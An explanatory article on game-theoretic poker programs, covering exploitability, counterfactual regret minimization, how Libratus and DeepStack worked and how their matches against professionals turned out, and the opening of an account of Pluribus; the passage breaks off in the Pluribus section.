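# Libratus, Pluribus and language models: poker programs as a measure of game-theoretic strength

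## What are no-limit poker, equilibrium play and exploitability?

Libratus and Pluribus are computer programs that beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Libratus won in January 2017 with two players at the table, and Pluribus won in 2019 with six. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built both. Each program developed its strategy by playing against itself, without data from human games. Its algorithms, in a two-player game, approach a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. More recently, researchers have had general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play against programs of this kind. They measure a model's strategic skill by how much it loses.

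Poker is an imperfect-information game because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so a chess program can look for the best move in the current position. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action in poker depends on how often the player takes it. For example, a player has to bluff sometimes, but bluffing all the time is bad play.

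### The rules

A hand of poker, meaning one deal from start to finish, opens with two forced bets. In the two-player form, heads-up poker, the dealer puts the small blind into the pot and the other player puts in the big blind, twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first of four betting rounds begins. Three community cards go face up on the table before the second round (the flop), a fourth before the third round (the turn) and a fifth before the last (the river). If neither player has given up, both show their cards, and the pot goes to whoever can make the stronger five-card hand from their own two cards and the five on the table. The dealer acts first before the flop and second in every later round. The players swap positions after each hand.

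On each turn, a player can fold (surrender the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. When there is no bet to match, a player checks or bets instead of calling or raising. In no-limit poker, a raise can be any whole number of chips up to the player's entire stack (an all-in bet), provided it is at least as large as both the big blind and the previous raise in that round.

That freedom makes the game enormous. Heads-up hold'em with fixed bet sizes has between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ decision points, depending on how one counts, and researchers had essentially solved it by 2015. The no-limit version that Libratus played has about 10¹⁶¹, compared with roughly 10¹⁷⁰ for Go.

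In that version, the big blind is 100 chips and both stacks return to 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, before every hand. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, for years the main contest between poker programs, used the same format. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a rival heads-up program, explains that the reset makes each hand an independent sample of the same game, because neither player carries a lead or a deficit into the next deal.

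*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes the rules for Pluribus's six-player games. The blinds are 50 and 100 dollars, and each player starts with 10,000 dollars, half the stack used in the heads-up matches. The players in seats one and two post the blinds. Seat three acts first in the opening round of betting, and seat one acts first in later rounds if its player has not folded. Players move one seat after each hand. A fold ends the hand in heads-up play, but at a six-player table it removes one player while the others compete for the pot.

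### Counting in big blinds

Stakes vary, so players measure results in big blinds. Researchers use thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand (mbb/hand, also written mbb/game or mbb/g). Poker players prefer big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100). Ten mbb/hand equals one bb/100.

Libratus beat its four human opponents by 147 mbb/hand, which is 0.147 of a big blind per hand, or 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. The university's press release, *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), converts this to "14.7 big blinds per game", which is a hundred times too high. With a big blind of 100 chips, 147 mbb/hand is 14.7 chips per hand, or about 1.76 million chips over the match's 120,000 hands. That is close to the total of roughly 1.8 million that the press release also reports. At 14.7 big blinds per hand, the total would have been about 176 million. The Gradient's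 article on the match, *Libratus*, gives the correct rate.

Two benchmarks help in interpreting all the later numbers. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a sizable margin, according to Moravčík and colleagues. A margin of 147 mbb/hand is almost three times that, but the luck of the cards would probably hide it from someone watching only a few hundred hands.

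### Strategies, ranges and the equilibrium guarantee

A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can be in. It covers all the cards the player might hold, including those that never turn up. This matters because an opponent who cannot see the cards has to respond to the whole rule.

The opponent can work out a player's range, which is all the hands the player could hold at a given point, with their probabilities. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes the calculation. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and at the start every pair that shares no card with the opponent's own hand is equally likely. After each action, the opponent multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the player's strategy takes that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities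 so that they sum to one. For example, if a player always raises with two aces and raises one time in ten with a seven and a two, then after a raise any given pair of aces is ten times as likely as any given seven-two.

So each bet reveals information about a player's hand, and randomizing controls how much. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, stress that the randomness is not noise around a single correct action. A player may need to bet a weak hand so that a bet doesn't always signal strength, and may do better to check a fairly strong one, but can't work this out from the hand alone.

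Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses, as long as no casino takes a fee from the pot. Research matches have no such fee. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Poker players call a computed approximation of one "game-theory optimal", or GTO. A best response is a strategy that wins the most against a given fixed strategy, and in an equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

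To prove the guarantee, let u(σ, τ) be the average winnings of the player in the dealer's seat when the dealer plays σ and the opponent plays τ. The opponent's average winnings are then −u(σ, τ). Let σ* and τ* form an equilibrium, and let v = u(σ*, τ*), the value of the game to the dealer.

- The opponent cannot gain by leaving τ*, so −u(σ*, τ) ≤ −v for every τ.
- Turn the signs round: u(σ*, τ) ≥ v for every τ. Whatever the opponent does, σ* earns the dealer at least v.
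- By the same argument τ* earns at least −v from the other seat.
- A player who uses σ* as dealer and τ* otherwise, and who swaps seats after every hand, therefore averages at least (v − v)/2 = 0.

One seat may well be better than the other, but alternating seats cancels the advantage. The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can still lose any session to bad cards. Equilibrium play also doesn't guarantee a large win. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time. Someone who does this breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, even though playing paper would win every round.

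Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is the game's value minus what the strategy earns against a best response. For a dealer's strategy σ, this is v minus the smallest u(σ, τ) over all opponent strategies τ. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. When the players alternate seats, the game's value is also zero, so exploitability is the rate at which a best-responding opponent would win.

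Any opponent's true winning rate against a fixed strategy is a lower bound on that strategy's exploitability, but not an upper bound, because a best response must do at least as well and may do better.

### A bluffing game worked through

A situation with a single bet is enough to illustrate all of these concepts. Chris Ferguson, a poker champion who also played against Pluribus, and the mathematician Tom Ferguson analyse this situation in *The Endgame in Poker* under the name "Basic Endgame". It resembles the last betting round of a real hand.

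Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot. The bettor is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and knows which. The caller holds a hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor may bet exactly 100 or check, and after a check the better hand takes the pot. Facing a bet, the caller may fold or call. For simplicity, each player's result is what they win or lose from this point on, and the chips already in the pot count as belonging to neither player. The two results always sum to 100, so one player's gain is still the other's loss.

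The bettor should bet with the unbeatable hand, because checking wins 100, while betting wins 100 if the caller folds and 200 if the caller calls. The bettor then only has to decide how often to bluff with the worthless hand.

The caller risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If the bettor is bluffing with probability x, calling earns 200x − 100(1 − x) on average, and folding earns nothing. The two are equal at x = 1/3, so the caller should always fold if less than a third of the bets are bluffs and always call if more are. To leave the caller no profitable reply, the bettor must make exactly one bet in three a bluff. Since the bettor bets every unbeatable hand, this means also betting half of the worthless hands.

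A bettor with a worthless hand earns nothing by checking. A bluff wins 100 when the caller folds and loses 100 when the caller calls, so it breaks even if the caller calls half the time. The bettor should always bluff if the caller calls less often than that, and never bluff if the caller calls more often.

In equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless hands and the caller calls half of the bets. An unbeatable hand then earns 200 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 150. A worthless hand earns zero on average, whether the bettor bluffs or not. Across both kinds of hand, the bettor averages 75 and the caller 25, even though each holds the better hand half the time.

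Now suppose the bettor never bluffs. Against the equilibrium caller, the unbeatable hands still earn 150 and the worthless ones still earn zero, so the average stays at 75 and the flaw does not show in the score. But if the caller folds to every bet, the unbeatable hands earn only the 100 in the pot, and the average drops to 50. No caller can push it lower, so the exploitability of never bluffing is 75 − 50 = 25.

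For any bluffing frequency q and calling frequency c, as long as the bettor bets all the unbeatable hands, the bettor's average is 50 + 50c + 50q(1 − 2c). Setting c to one half makes q vanish from the formula, and every bluffing frequency earns 75. Here are the averages for four ways of betting:

| Bettor | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls | Exploitability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
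| Bluffs with half the worthless hands | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Never bluffs | 50 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Always bluffs | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Never bets at all | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The middle column shows how each bettor does on average against an equilibrium opponent. The result is the same for the perfect bettor, the one who never bluffs and the one who always bluffs.

Exploiting the flaw is risky because the opponent may adapt. A caller who always folds gains 25 chips against a bettor who never bluffs, but if the bettor notices and starts bluffing with every weak hand, the caller ends up with nothing instead of the guaranteed 25. Brown and Sandholm give this risk as the reason Libratus largely does not look for its opponents' weaknesses.

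### EV mistakes and frequency mistakes

In the last row of the table, the bettor makes a different kind of error by checking even the unbeatable hands. This bettor is as exploitable as one who never bluffs, but also loses 25 chips to the equilibrium caller. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes EV mistakes from frequency mistakes. An EV (expected value) mistake is an action that loses expected value even against an equilibrium opponent, such as checking an unbeatable hand. A frequency mistake is an acceptable action taken with the wrong probability. Never bluffing is a frequency mistake because checking a worthless hand is fine in any single instance but wrong to do every time.

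Rock-paper-scissors has no EV mistakes, because every option breaks even against the equilibrium. The only way to play badly is to choose options with the wrong frequencies. Poker has many mistakes of both kinds. Provost and colleagues run a public test in which language models play against a near-equilibrium program that does not adapt to them, and they acknowledge that such a test detects only EV mistakes.

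Frequency mistakes are easy to make and to overlook. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When the prizes are symmetric, the equilibrium is to choose each option half the time. As the player who wants a match, Gemma 4 picked the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster had put each option first equally often, so the overall frequency was exactly one half, even though anyone who knew the order of the list could have predicted every choice.

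Real poker programs can have very large hidden flaws. Lisý and Bowling's local best response test measures some of them using full access to a program's strategy. It tracks the program's exact range and at each turn takes the action that would win most if nobody bet again. This is a crude but legal way to play, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The three best programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 24 mbb/hand of one another. When Moravčík and colleagues reported local best response results for two of them, Slumbot was losing up to 4,020 mbb/hand and Act1 up to 3,302. Folding every hand would have lost 750. Neither program was an equilibrium player, so their losses mix both kinds of error and the case is less clear-cut than the bluffing game. Still, a close match between two programs is little evidence of how much either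 could lose in the worst case.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) made the comparison exactly in *Approximate Exploitability* by using Leduc poker, a miniature game with six cards. They trained a player with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and it lost 0.72 chips per hand to a near-equilibrium strategy. That match revealed only about a third of its weakness, because against a best response it would have lost about 2.4 chips per hand, slightly more than a player who acts at random would.

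### What strength means with two players, and with more

For two players, game-theoretic strength means low exploitability. The less a strategy loses to the opponent best equipped to beat it, the stronger it is. A match against a near-equilibrium program measures only part of this. A heavy loss proves that a player is weak, but a small loss or a draw shows only that the player makes few EV mistakes, not whether it takes each action at the right frequency. Exploitability can't be calculated exactly in heads-up no-limit hold'em, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game tree, which is too large to search in full.

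Exploitability ranks Slumbot below a player who folds every hand, although Slumbot would win 750 mbb/hand from that player. Timbers and colleagues raise the same problem with chess, where a strong program that loses to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also asking how hard the winning reply is to find. That seems right, and it is a reason to consider results against ordinary opponents as well as the worst case.

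With three or more players, the guarantee against losing no longer holds. The proof above used the fact that the opponent cannot gain to show that the dealer cannot lose, which works only if any chips the dealer loses must go to that one opponent. At a larger table, one player's bad decision can move chips from a second player to a third. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm add that if players each compute an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. For Pluribus, they dropped equilibrium as the goal and aimed only to beat strong humans consistently, rather than guarantee a result against every possible opponent.

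## How did Libratus work, and what did its match against professionals establish?

Before its match, Libratus computed a coarse strategy for the whole game. During play it computed a finer strategy for the later betting rounds of each hand, and overnight it filled gaps in the coarse strategy. All three steps relied on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better.

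### Regret matching

The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the action the player took, with everyone else's choices unchanged. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) gives an example from rock-paper-scissors with a one-dollar stake. A player picks rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

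Regret matching turns these numbers into the player's next strategy. Let R(a) be the sum of the regrets for action a over all rounds so far, and let R⁺(a) be R(a) if that is positive and zero otherwise. The next strategy picks action a with probability

R⁺(a) / (sum of R⁺ over all actions).

If no action has a positive total regret, every action gets the same probability. After the loss to paper, the probabilities are 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. Suppose the player then picks scissors and loses to rock. That round adds regrets of 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2. The next probabilities are therefore 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

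This method would be a poor way to play against a person. Neller and Lanctot point out that an opponent who knew it could do the same calculations, predict each bias and exploit it before the player's regrets corrected it. The method is useful in simulation, where both sides use it and the program keeps only the average of all the strategies they played.

### From one choice to a whole hand of poker

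A poker hand involves several decisions, and the result comes only at the end. A regret total for every complete strategy would be hopeless, because there are far too many strategies. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced CFR in 2007 to get round this. CFR keeps a total for each action at each decision point, meaning a situation as the player sees it: the player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. After each round of self-play, it adds the following amount to the total for action a at decision point I:

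π(I) × [u(I, a) − u(I)].

Here u(I) is the player's average result from that point on under the current strategies, and u(I, a) is the average if the player takes action a there. The weight π(I) is the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would let the player reach that point if the player were trying to. The regret is called counterfactual because of this assumption. Because the weight excludes the player's own probabilities, CFR keeps learning about lines of play that the player's current strategy avoids.

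In the bluffing game from the previous section, suppose the bettor begins by bluffing with every worthless hand and the caller begins by calling half the time. Half of the bets are bluffs, so calling earns 50 on average, folding earns nothing, and the caller's mixture earns 25. The caller always faces a bet, so the weight is 1, and the regrets are +25 for calling and −25 for folding. In the second round, the caller therefore calls every bet. Bluffing now loses money, and by the third round the bettor never bluffs. Calling then loses money, so the caller's regret for folding grows, and the caller starts folding again in the fourth round. The strategies keep swinging, but the average bluffing and calling frequencies both approach their equilibrium value of one half.

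Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game never exceeds the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points, so regret matching can run at each point independently. Average regret per round then falls towards zero. Its upper limit after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so halving that limit takes four times as many rounds.

It remains to show how low regret leads to equilibrium. As before, u(σ, τ) is the dealer's average winnings from playing σ against τ. Let σ̄ and τ̄ be the two players' average strategies over the whole run, and let w be the dealer's average winnings during it. Suppose that neither player's average regret exceeds ε.

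- No fixed strategy would have earned the dealer more than ε above w. Playing one strategy against each of the opponent's past strategies in turn earns the same, on average, as playing it against τ̄. So u(σ, τ̄) ≤ w + ε for every σ.
- The opponent's winnings are the dealer's losses, so the same argument gives u(σ̄, τ) ≥ w − ε for every τ.
- In particular, u(σ̄, τ̄) ≥ w − ε. The dealer can therefore gain at most 2ε by leaving σ̄, and likewise the opponent by leaving τ̄.

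As ε shrinks, the pair of average strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium. The second step works only because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the proof does not apply to a six-player table. In a game with several decisions, the average must also weight each round's strategy at a decision point by how likely the player was, under that round's strategy, to take the actions leading there.

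### What CFR achieved in limit hold'em

Zinkevich and colleagues first applied CFR to heads-up limit hold'em, the form with fixed bet sizes. They shrank the game by grouping similar cards, and after two billion rounds of self-play, a best response could win only 2.2 mbb/hand from the resulting strategy. But that best response was confined to the shrunken game, and an opponent who could tell all the cards apart might have won much more.

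Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, removed that qualification in 2015. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how it handled the full game without grouping different hands. It used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero, so that an action with a bad record comes back into use as soon as it starts to do well. A cluster of 4,800 processor cores made 1,579 passes through the entire game tree in 68.5 days. A best response would win 0.986 mbb/hand against the resulting strategy.

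They call this "essentially" solved because luck could still outweigh a perfect opponent's advantage after a lifetime of play. Against a strategy with an exploitability of 1 mbb/hand, someone who played the best response without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

Bowling and colleagues also matched Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they knew exactly. One of them, Hyperborean 2009, lost only about 19 mbb/hand to Cepheus, although a best response could win 441 mbb/hand from it. This is a cleaner example of a hidden flaw than Slumbot's close results in competition, because Cepheus plays almost an equilibrium strategy.

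### The blueprint

No-limit hold'em has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to go through even once. Brown and Sandholm therefore had to solve an abstraction, a much smaller game that keeps as much of the original's strategic character as possible. They call the solution a blueprint.

Their abstraction leaves out most bet sizes. It keeps mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot, which Brown and Sandholm chose based on what earlier poker programs commonly bet. An optimization algorithm picked some of the sizes for the first few actions. The abstraction also makes similar hands share a strategy. For example, a king-high flush (five cards of one suit) plays much like a queen-high flush. Libratus kept all hands separate in the first two betting rounds. It sorted 55 million card combinations into 2.5 million groups in the third round, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million groups in the fourth.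 Brown and Sandholm (2017) put the size of the abstract game at 10¹² decision points in *Libratus: The Superhuman AI for No-Limit Poker*.

They solved it with Monte Carlo CFR, which samples only parts of the game tree. In each simulated hand, one player tries every available action and updates the regrets, while the other plays its current strategy. Then they swap roles. Brown and Sandholm added a shortcut that usually skips actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times as fast. The shortcut also improved the strategies for grouped hands. Hands in the same group share a strategy even when they call for different play, and skipping bad actions stops hands that would never reach a situation from influencing how the group plays there.

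The blueprint played respectably but no better than existing programs. It lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand to Baby Tartanian8, the same researchers' program, which had won the 2016 computer competition.

One weakness of any such blueprint is that it includes only some bet sizes. Programs usually treated any other bet as the nearest included size. That is harmless if an opponent bets 101 chips and the blueprint includes 100, but the right reply to a bet of 150 may differ a lot from the replies to both 100 and 200. Adding many more sizes would make the abstract game too large to solve.

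### Why a subgame can't be solved alone

Libratus avoided much of this problem by computing new strategies during play. At any point in a hand, the subgame is everything that could still happen given the public cards and the betting so far, including every possible pair of private cards. The best strategy in a poker subgame can depend on what the opponent would have earned in other parts of the game, so a program can't analyse the subgame in isolation, as a chess program can with the current position.

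Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only the first player sees it. That player can either sell the coin or keep it and let the second player guess how it landed. Selling earns the first player 50 cents on average if the coin is heads and loses 50 cents on average if it is tails. If the coin is kept, the first player loses a dollar when the guess is correct and wins a dollar when it is wrong.

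The guesser's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, even though nothing in the guessing stage distinguishes heads from tails. Keeping a heads coin then earns the first player 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 on average, the same as selling it. Keeping a tails coin earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50, also the same as selling it. The first player averages zero overall and can do no better.

Swapping the two sale prices, so that tails is the lucky side, changes the best strategy to guessing heads 75% of the time and tails 25%, even though the guessing stage is the same. The sale prices matter because they determine which coins the first player is tempted to keep. In poker, the equivalent of selling is any other line of betting the opponent could have chosen earlier in the hand.

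An obvious approach, which Brown and Sandholm call unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, calculate the opponent's range from it, and find the best strategy against that range. Suppose a Coin Toss blueprint has the first player keep three-quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. Then 60% of the coins that reach the guesser are heads, and the unsafe solution is to guess heads every time. The first player can then sell every heads coin and keep every tails coin, earning 75 cents on average instead of zero.

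### Safe subgame solving

To protect against an opponent who has departed from the blueprint, a safe method adds a choice at the start of the subgame. With each hand they might hold, the opponent can either enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff equal to the most that hand could earn against the blueprint. The solver then finds an equilibrium of this larger game. Libratus could always play the blueprint inside the subgame, which would make entering worth no more than the fixed payoff for any hand. The equilibrium must be at least as good for Libratus, so no opposing hand ends up better off than the blueprint allowed.

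This guarantee is weak on its own because the blueprint already satisfies it. A solver can return the blueprint unchanged, faults included, and still count as safe. Libratus used the method with two changes to improve its results.

Libratus replaced the strict upper limits on what each hand could earn with estimates from the blueprint. A poor strategy can still give a good estimate of value, so these estimates can be useful even though subgame solving exists because the blueprint's strategy is not good enough. In a smaller poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% as large as the original. A best response could win 112 mbb/hand against its strategy for one of the two players, but the abstraction estimated the value of the game to the other player at 35 mbb/hand, close to the correct figure of about 37.

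Libratus also did not defend equally against all hands. A two and a seven of different suits is the worst starting hand, and an opponent should fold it at once. Older safe methods still ruled out any strategy that helped this hand slightly in a later subgame, even if the strategy defended better against more plausible hands. Libratus raised the fixed payoff for each hand by the size of the mistake the opponent must have made to reach the subgame with it. The solver could then focus on hands that a sensible opponent would hold.

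When the values are estimates, safety is only approximate. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the correct value, a version of their method produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change to the subgames could achieve. Nobody can calculate Δ for full no-limit hold'em, because that would require the exact values. Libratus also used unsafe solving, which the theorem does not cover, at the start of the third betting round in each hand that reached it, and safe solving after that. Brown and Sandholm used unsafe solving there because it needs less precomputed information and works well in certain situations.

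The experimental evidence comes from poker games small enough for Brown and Sandholm to calculate exploitability exactly, in mbb/hand:

| Game | Blueprint alone | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, two betting rounds | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large, two betting rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three betting rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. Unsafe solving cut it further in one game, but in another it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint alone. The scale of the figures for the small game is uncertain, because Brown and Sandholm's earlier paper on subgame solving gives 9.13, 0.55 and 2.26 for what appear to be the same runs, a tenth of the values here. The ratios between the methods are the same in both papers.

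Libratus repeated the process within a hand. Each time the opponent made a bet that was not in the current abstraction, Libratus built and solved a new subgame containing that exact bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. They tested it in a small game where the opponent could use a bet size missing from the abstraction. Rounding the bet to a nearby size left the program exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand, and nested safe solving reduced this to 119.

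Solving during play also let Libratus vary its own bet sizes from hand to hand. When it first solved a subgame in each hand, it could scale them all up or down by a random amount of up to 8%, so opponents kept facing sizes they had not studied.

Nested solving also clearly helped against Baby Tartanian8. Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand with it, while the blueprint lost by 8 ± 15. Libratus still won by 59 ± 28 when Brown and Sandholm restricted it to bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 was designed to handle, so the gain did not come mainly from using bets unfamiliar to the older program.

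### Overnight repairs

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually followed its blueprint strategy, rounding any bet size the blueprint didn't include to a nearby one that it did. The blueprint included many bet sizes for these rounds, so the rounding errors were small, but strong opponents could look for them.

Libratus used that search to decide which gaps in its blueprint to fill. At the end of each day, it picked the first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm had enough computing power to work on about three sizes a night. If the calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the new size to the blueprint, along with its replies to that bet.

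Each repair was a better approximation of equilibrium in one part of the game, and it would work against anyone who made the same bet. Libratus did not model the players or look for their weaknesses. As a partial exception, the calculation for some repairs assumed that the opponent would always use the new bet size, which Brown and Sandholm concede is riskier and somewhat exploitative. Libratus used these repairs only if the opponent did choose that size most of the time.

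### The January 2017 match

Four professionals who specialized in heads-up no-limit hold'em, including Jason Les and Jimmy Chou, played a combined 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. An earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, had lost to professionals by 91 mbb/hand in 2015. Moravčík and colleagues cite the Claudico match as evidence that even 80,000 hands may be too few to distinguish players of clearly different skill.

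The players had a financial incentive to play well. Each was guaranteed 20,000 dollars from a prize pool of 200,000, and each player's share of the remaining 120,000 depended on how far they finished ahead of the worst of the four. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Brown describes the players as "studying and strategizing together throughout the event". He told the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center that his team had not tested Libratus against professionals beforehand, and that these four "did everything I was afraid they'd do".

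Libratus won by 147 mbb/hand and beat each of the four professionals individually. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that luck alone would produce a result this extreme about twice in 10,000 such matches. The calculation treats the hands as independent and the players' strategies as fixed, although both sides adapted over the 20 days. Taken at face value, the p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand and a 95% confidence interval from about 70 to 225. The size of the margin is therefore quite uncertain, but even the bottom of that range is above the 50 mbb/hand that professionals consider sizable.

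The match score does not establish whether the overnight repairs made Libratus stronger. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reports a lead of 459,154 chips after 49,240 hands, at the end of day nine, or 93 mbb/hand, and quotes Chou saying that "the bot gets better and better every day". To finish at 147 mbb/hand, Libratus must have won about 184 mbb/hand over the rest of the match, twice the earlier rate. But given the variance implied by the p-value, the difference between the two periods has a standard error of about 80 mbb/hand, so a gap of 91 could easily be chance. A match with the repairs switched off would have tested their effect, but Brown and Sandholm do not report one.

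The result establishes superhuman play in heads-up no-limit hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds. The professionals were suitable opponents for this test, they had weeks and a financial incentive to find a flaw, and all of them lost. Libratus reached this level without learning from human games. It used the professionals' bets only to choose which parts of its blueprint to repair.

The match did not establish that Libratus has low exploitability in the full game. Exploitability was measured exactly only in small test games, and four professionals looking for weaknesses over 20 days may miss some that a best response would exploit. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play heads-up poker for money, and Spice reports that Strategic Machine, a company Sandholm founded, holds an exclusive licence to the technology. Outside researchers therefore could not test Libratus as Lisý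 and Bowling had tested Slumbot. No one has solved heads-up no-limit hold'em in the sense that Cepheus solved limit hold'em.

The match also provides no evidence that Libratus could exploit weak players, which it largely did not try to do. A program of this type can still win more from weaker players. When Bowling and colleagues put Cepheus online and sorted its regular opponents into five tiers by results, it won 225 mbb/hand from the weakest tier and 87 from the strongest, without adapting to anyone. Weaker players make more EV mistakes, which lose money even against an equilibrium opponent.

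### The computing cost

Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante*, written before the match, puts the computing behind Libratus at about 15 million core hours (one processor core running for one hour), compared with 2 to 3 million for Claudico. It adds that the computation would continue during the match. Brown and Sandholm later put the total at about 25 million, with 13 million used for experiments and evaluation, 6 million for the blueprint, 3 million for subgame solving and 3 million for the overnight repairs.

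The strategy Libratus played in the match thus took about 12 million core hours to compute. The blueprint alone took less computation than Cepheus, which used 900 core-years, or nearly 8 million core hours. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* describes a later heads-up program that needed much less computing power and beat two earlier leading programs using a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

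### DeepStack's different route

DeepStack, the rival program by Moravčík and colleagues, beat professionals a few weeks before Libratus did. Each time it had to act, it solved the current situation without a blueprint, took one action from the solution and discarded the rest. Between decisions it kept only its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much the opponent could expect to earn with that hand. These limits serve the same purpose as the fixed payoffs in Libratus's subgames. DeepStack never needed to round an opponent's bet, even in the first betting round, because each calculation started from the actual size of the pot.

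Calculating to the end of the hand would have taken too long, so DeepStack looked only a few actions ahead and used neural networks to estimate what each hand was worth beyond that. The networks learned from random poker situations that the researchers had solved in advance, 10 million from the turn and 1 million from the flop. A single graphics card then solved each decision in under five seconds. The method has a guarantee, similar to the one for Libratus, that exploitability stays low if the networks' errors are small and CFR runs for long enough. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considered only a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

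DeepStack's match had many more opponents and far fewer hands against each. In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries signed up to play 3,000 hands each online, and could play up to four games at once. The top three would win 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 players finished. DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after AIVAT, a statistical correction for luck. It beat ten of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin. The eleventh lost an estimated 70 mbb/hand, which was not statistically significant.

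DeepStack's margin of 492 mbb/hand doesn't show that it was stronger than Libratus, although it is more than three times Libratus's 147. Brown and Sandholm note that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in the heads-up game. Most of them dropped out, and those who stayed did better than the full group, losing 394 mbb/hand. A player who fell behind early had little to gain by continuing, since fourth place paid nothing. Libratus faced a harder test against people and also beat the best earlier program. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack had no such result against that program.

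The evidence of low exploitability is stronger for DeepStack than for Libratus. Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack with local best response, a method that could win thousands of mbb/hand from Slumbot and Act1. It failed to exploit DeepStack and lost more than 350 mbb/hand. DeepStack may still have flaws that a cleverer opponent could find.

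## How did Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables?

Like Libratus, Pluribus computed a blueprint by playing against itself and solved subgames during play. Extra players make both steps harder. The number of ways a hand can continue grows exponentially with the number of players, so Pluribus, unlike Libratus, could not always calculate to the end of the hand. CFR also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium with more than two players, so Brown and Sandholm aimed instead to beat elite professionals consistently.

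Pluribus plays a fixed strategy. It does not track its opponents' habits, so it responds to a bet the same way whether a champion or a beginner makes it.

### A rough blueprint

Self-play began with all six players acting at random. Ordinary CFR weights every round equally, so the bad early rounds distort the regret totals for a long time. Pluribus used Linear CFR, which gives round 1 a weight of one, round 2 a weight of two, and so on. After 100 rounds, the first round makes up 1% of the total weight in ordinary CFR and about 0.02% in Linear CFR. Pluribus applied this weighting for the first 400 minutes of training, together with the random sampling that Libratus had used. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the weighting made the calculation converge about three times as fast.

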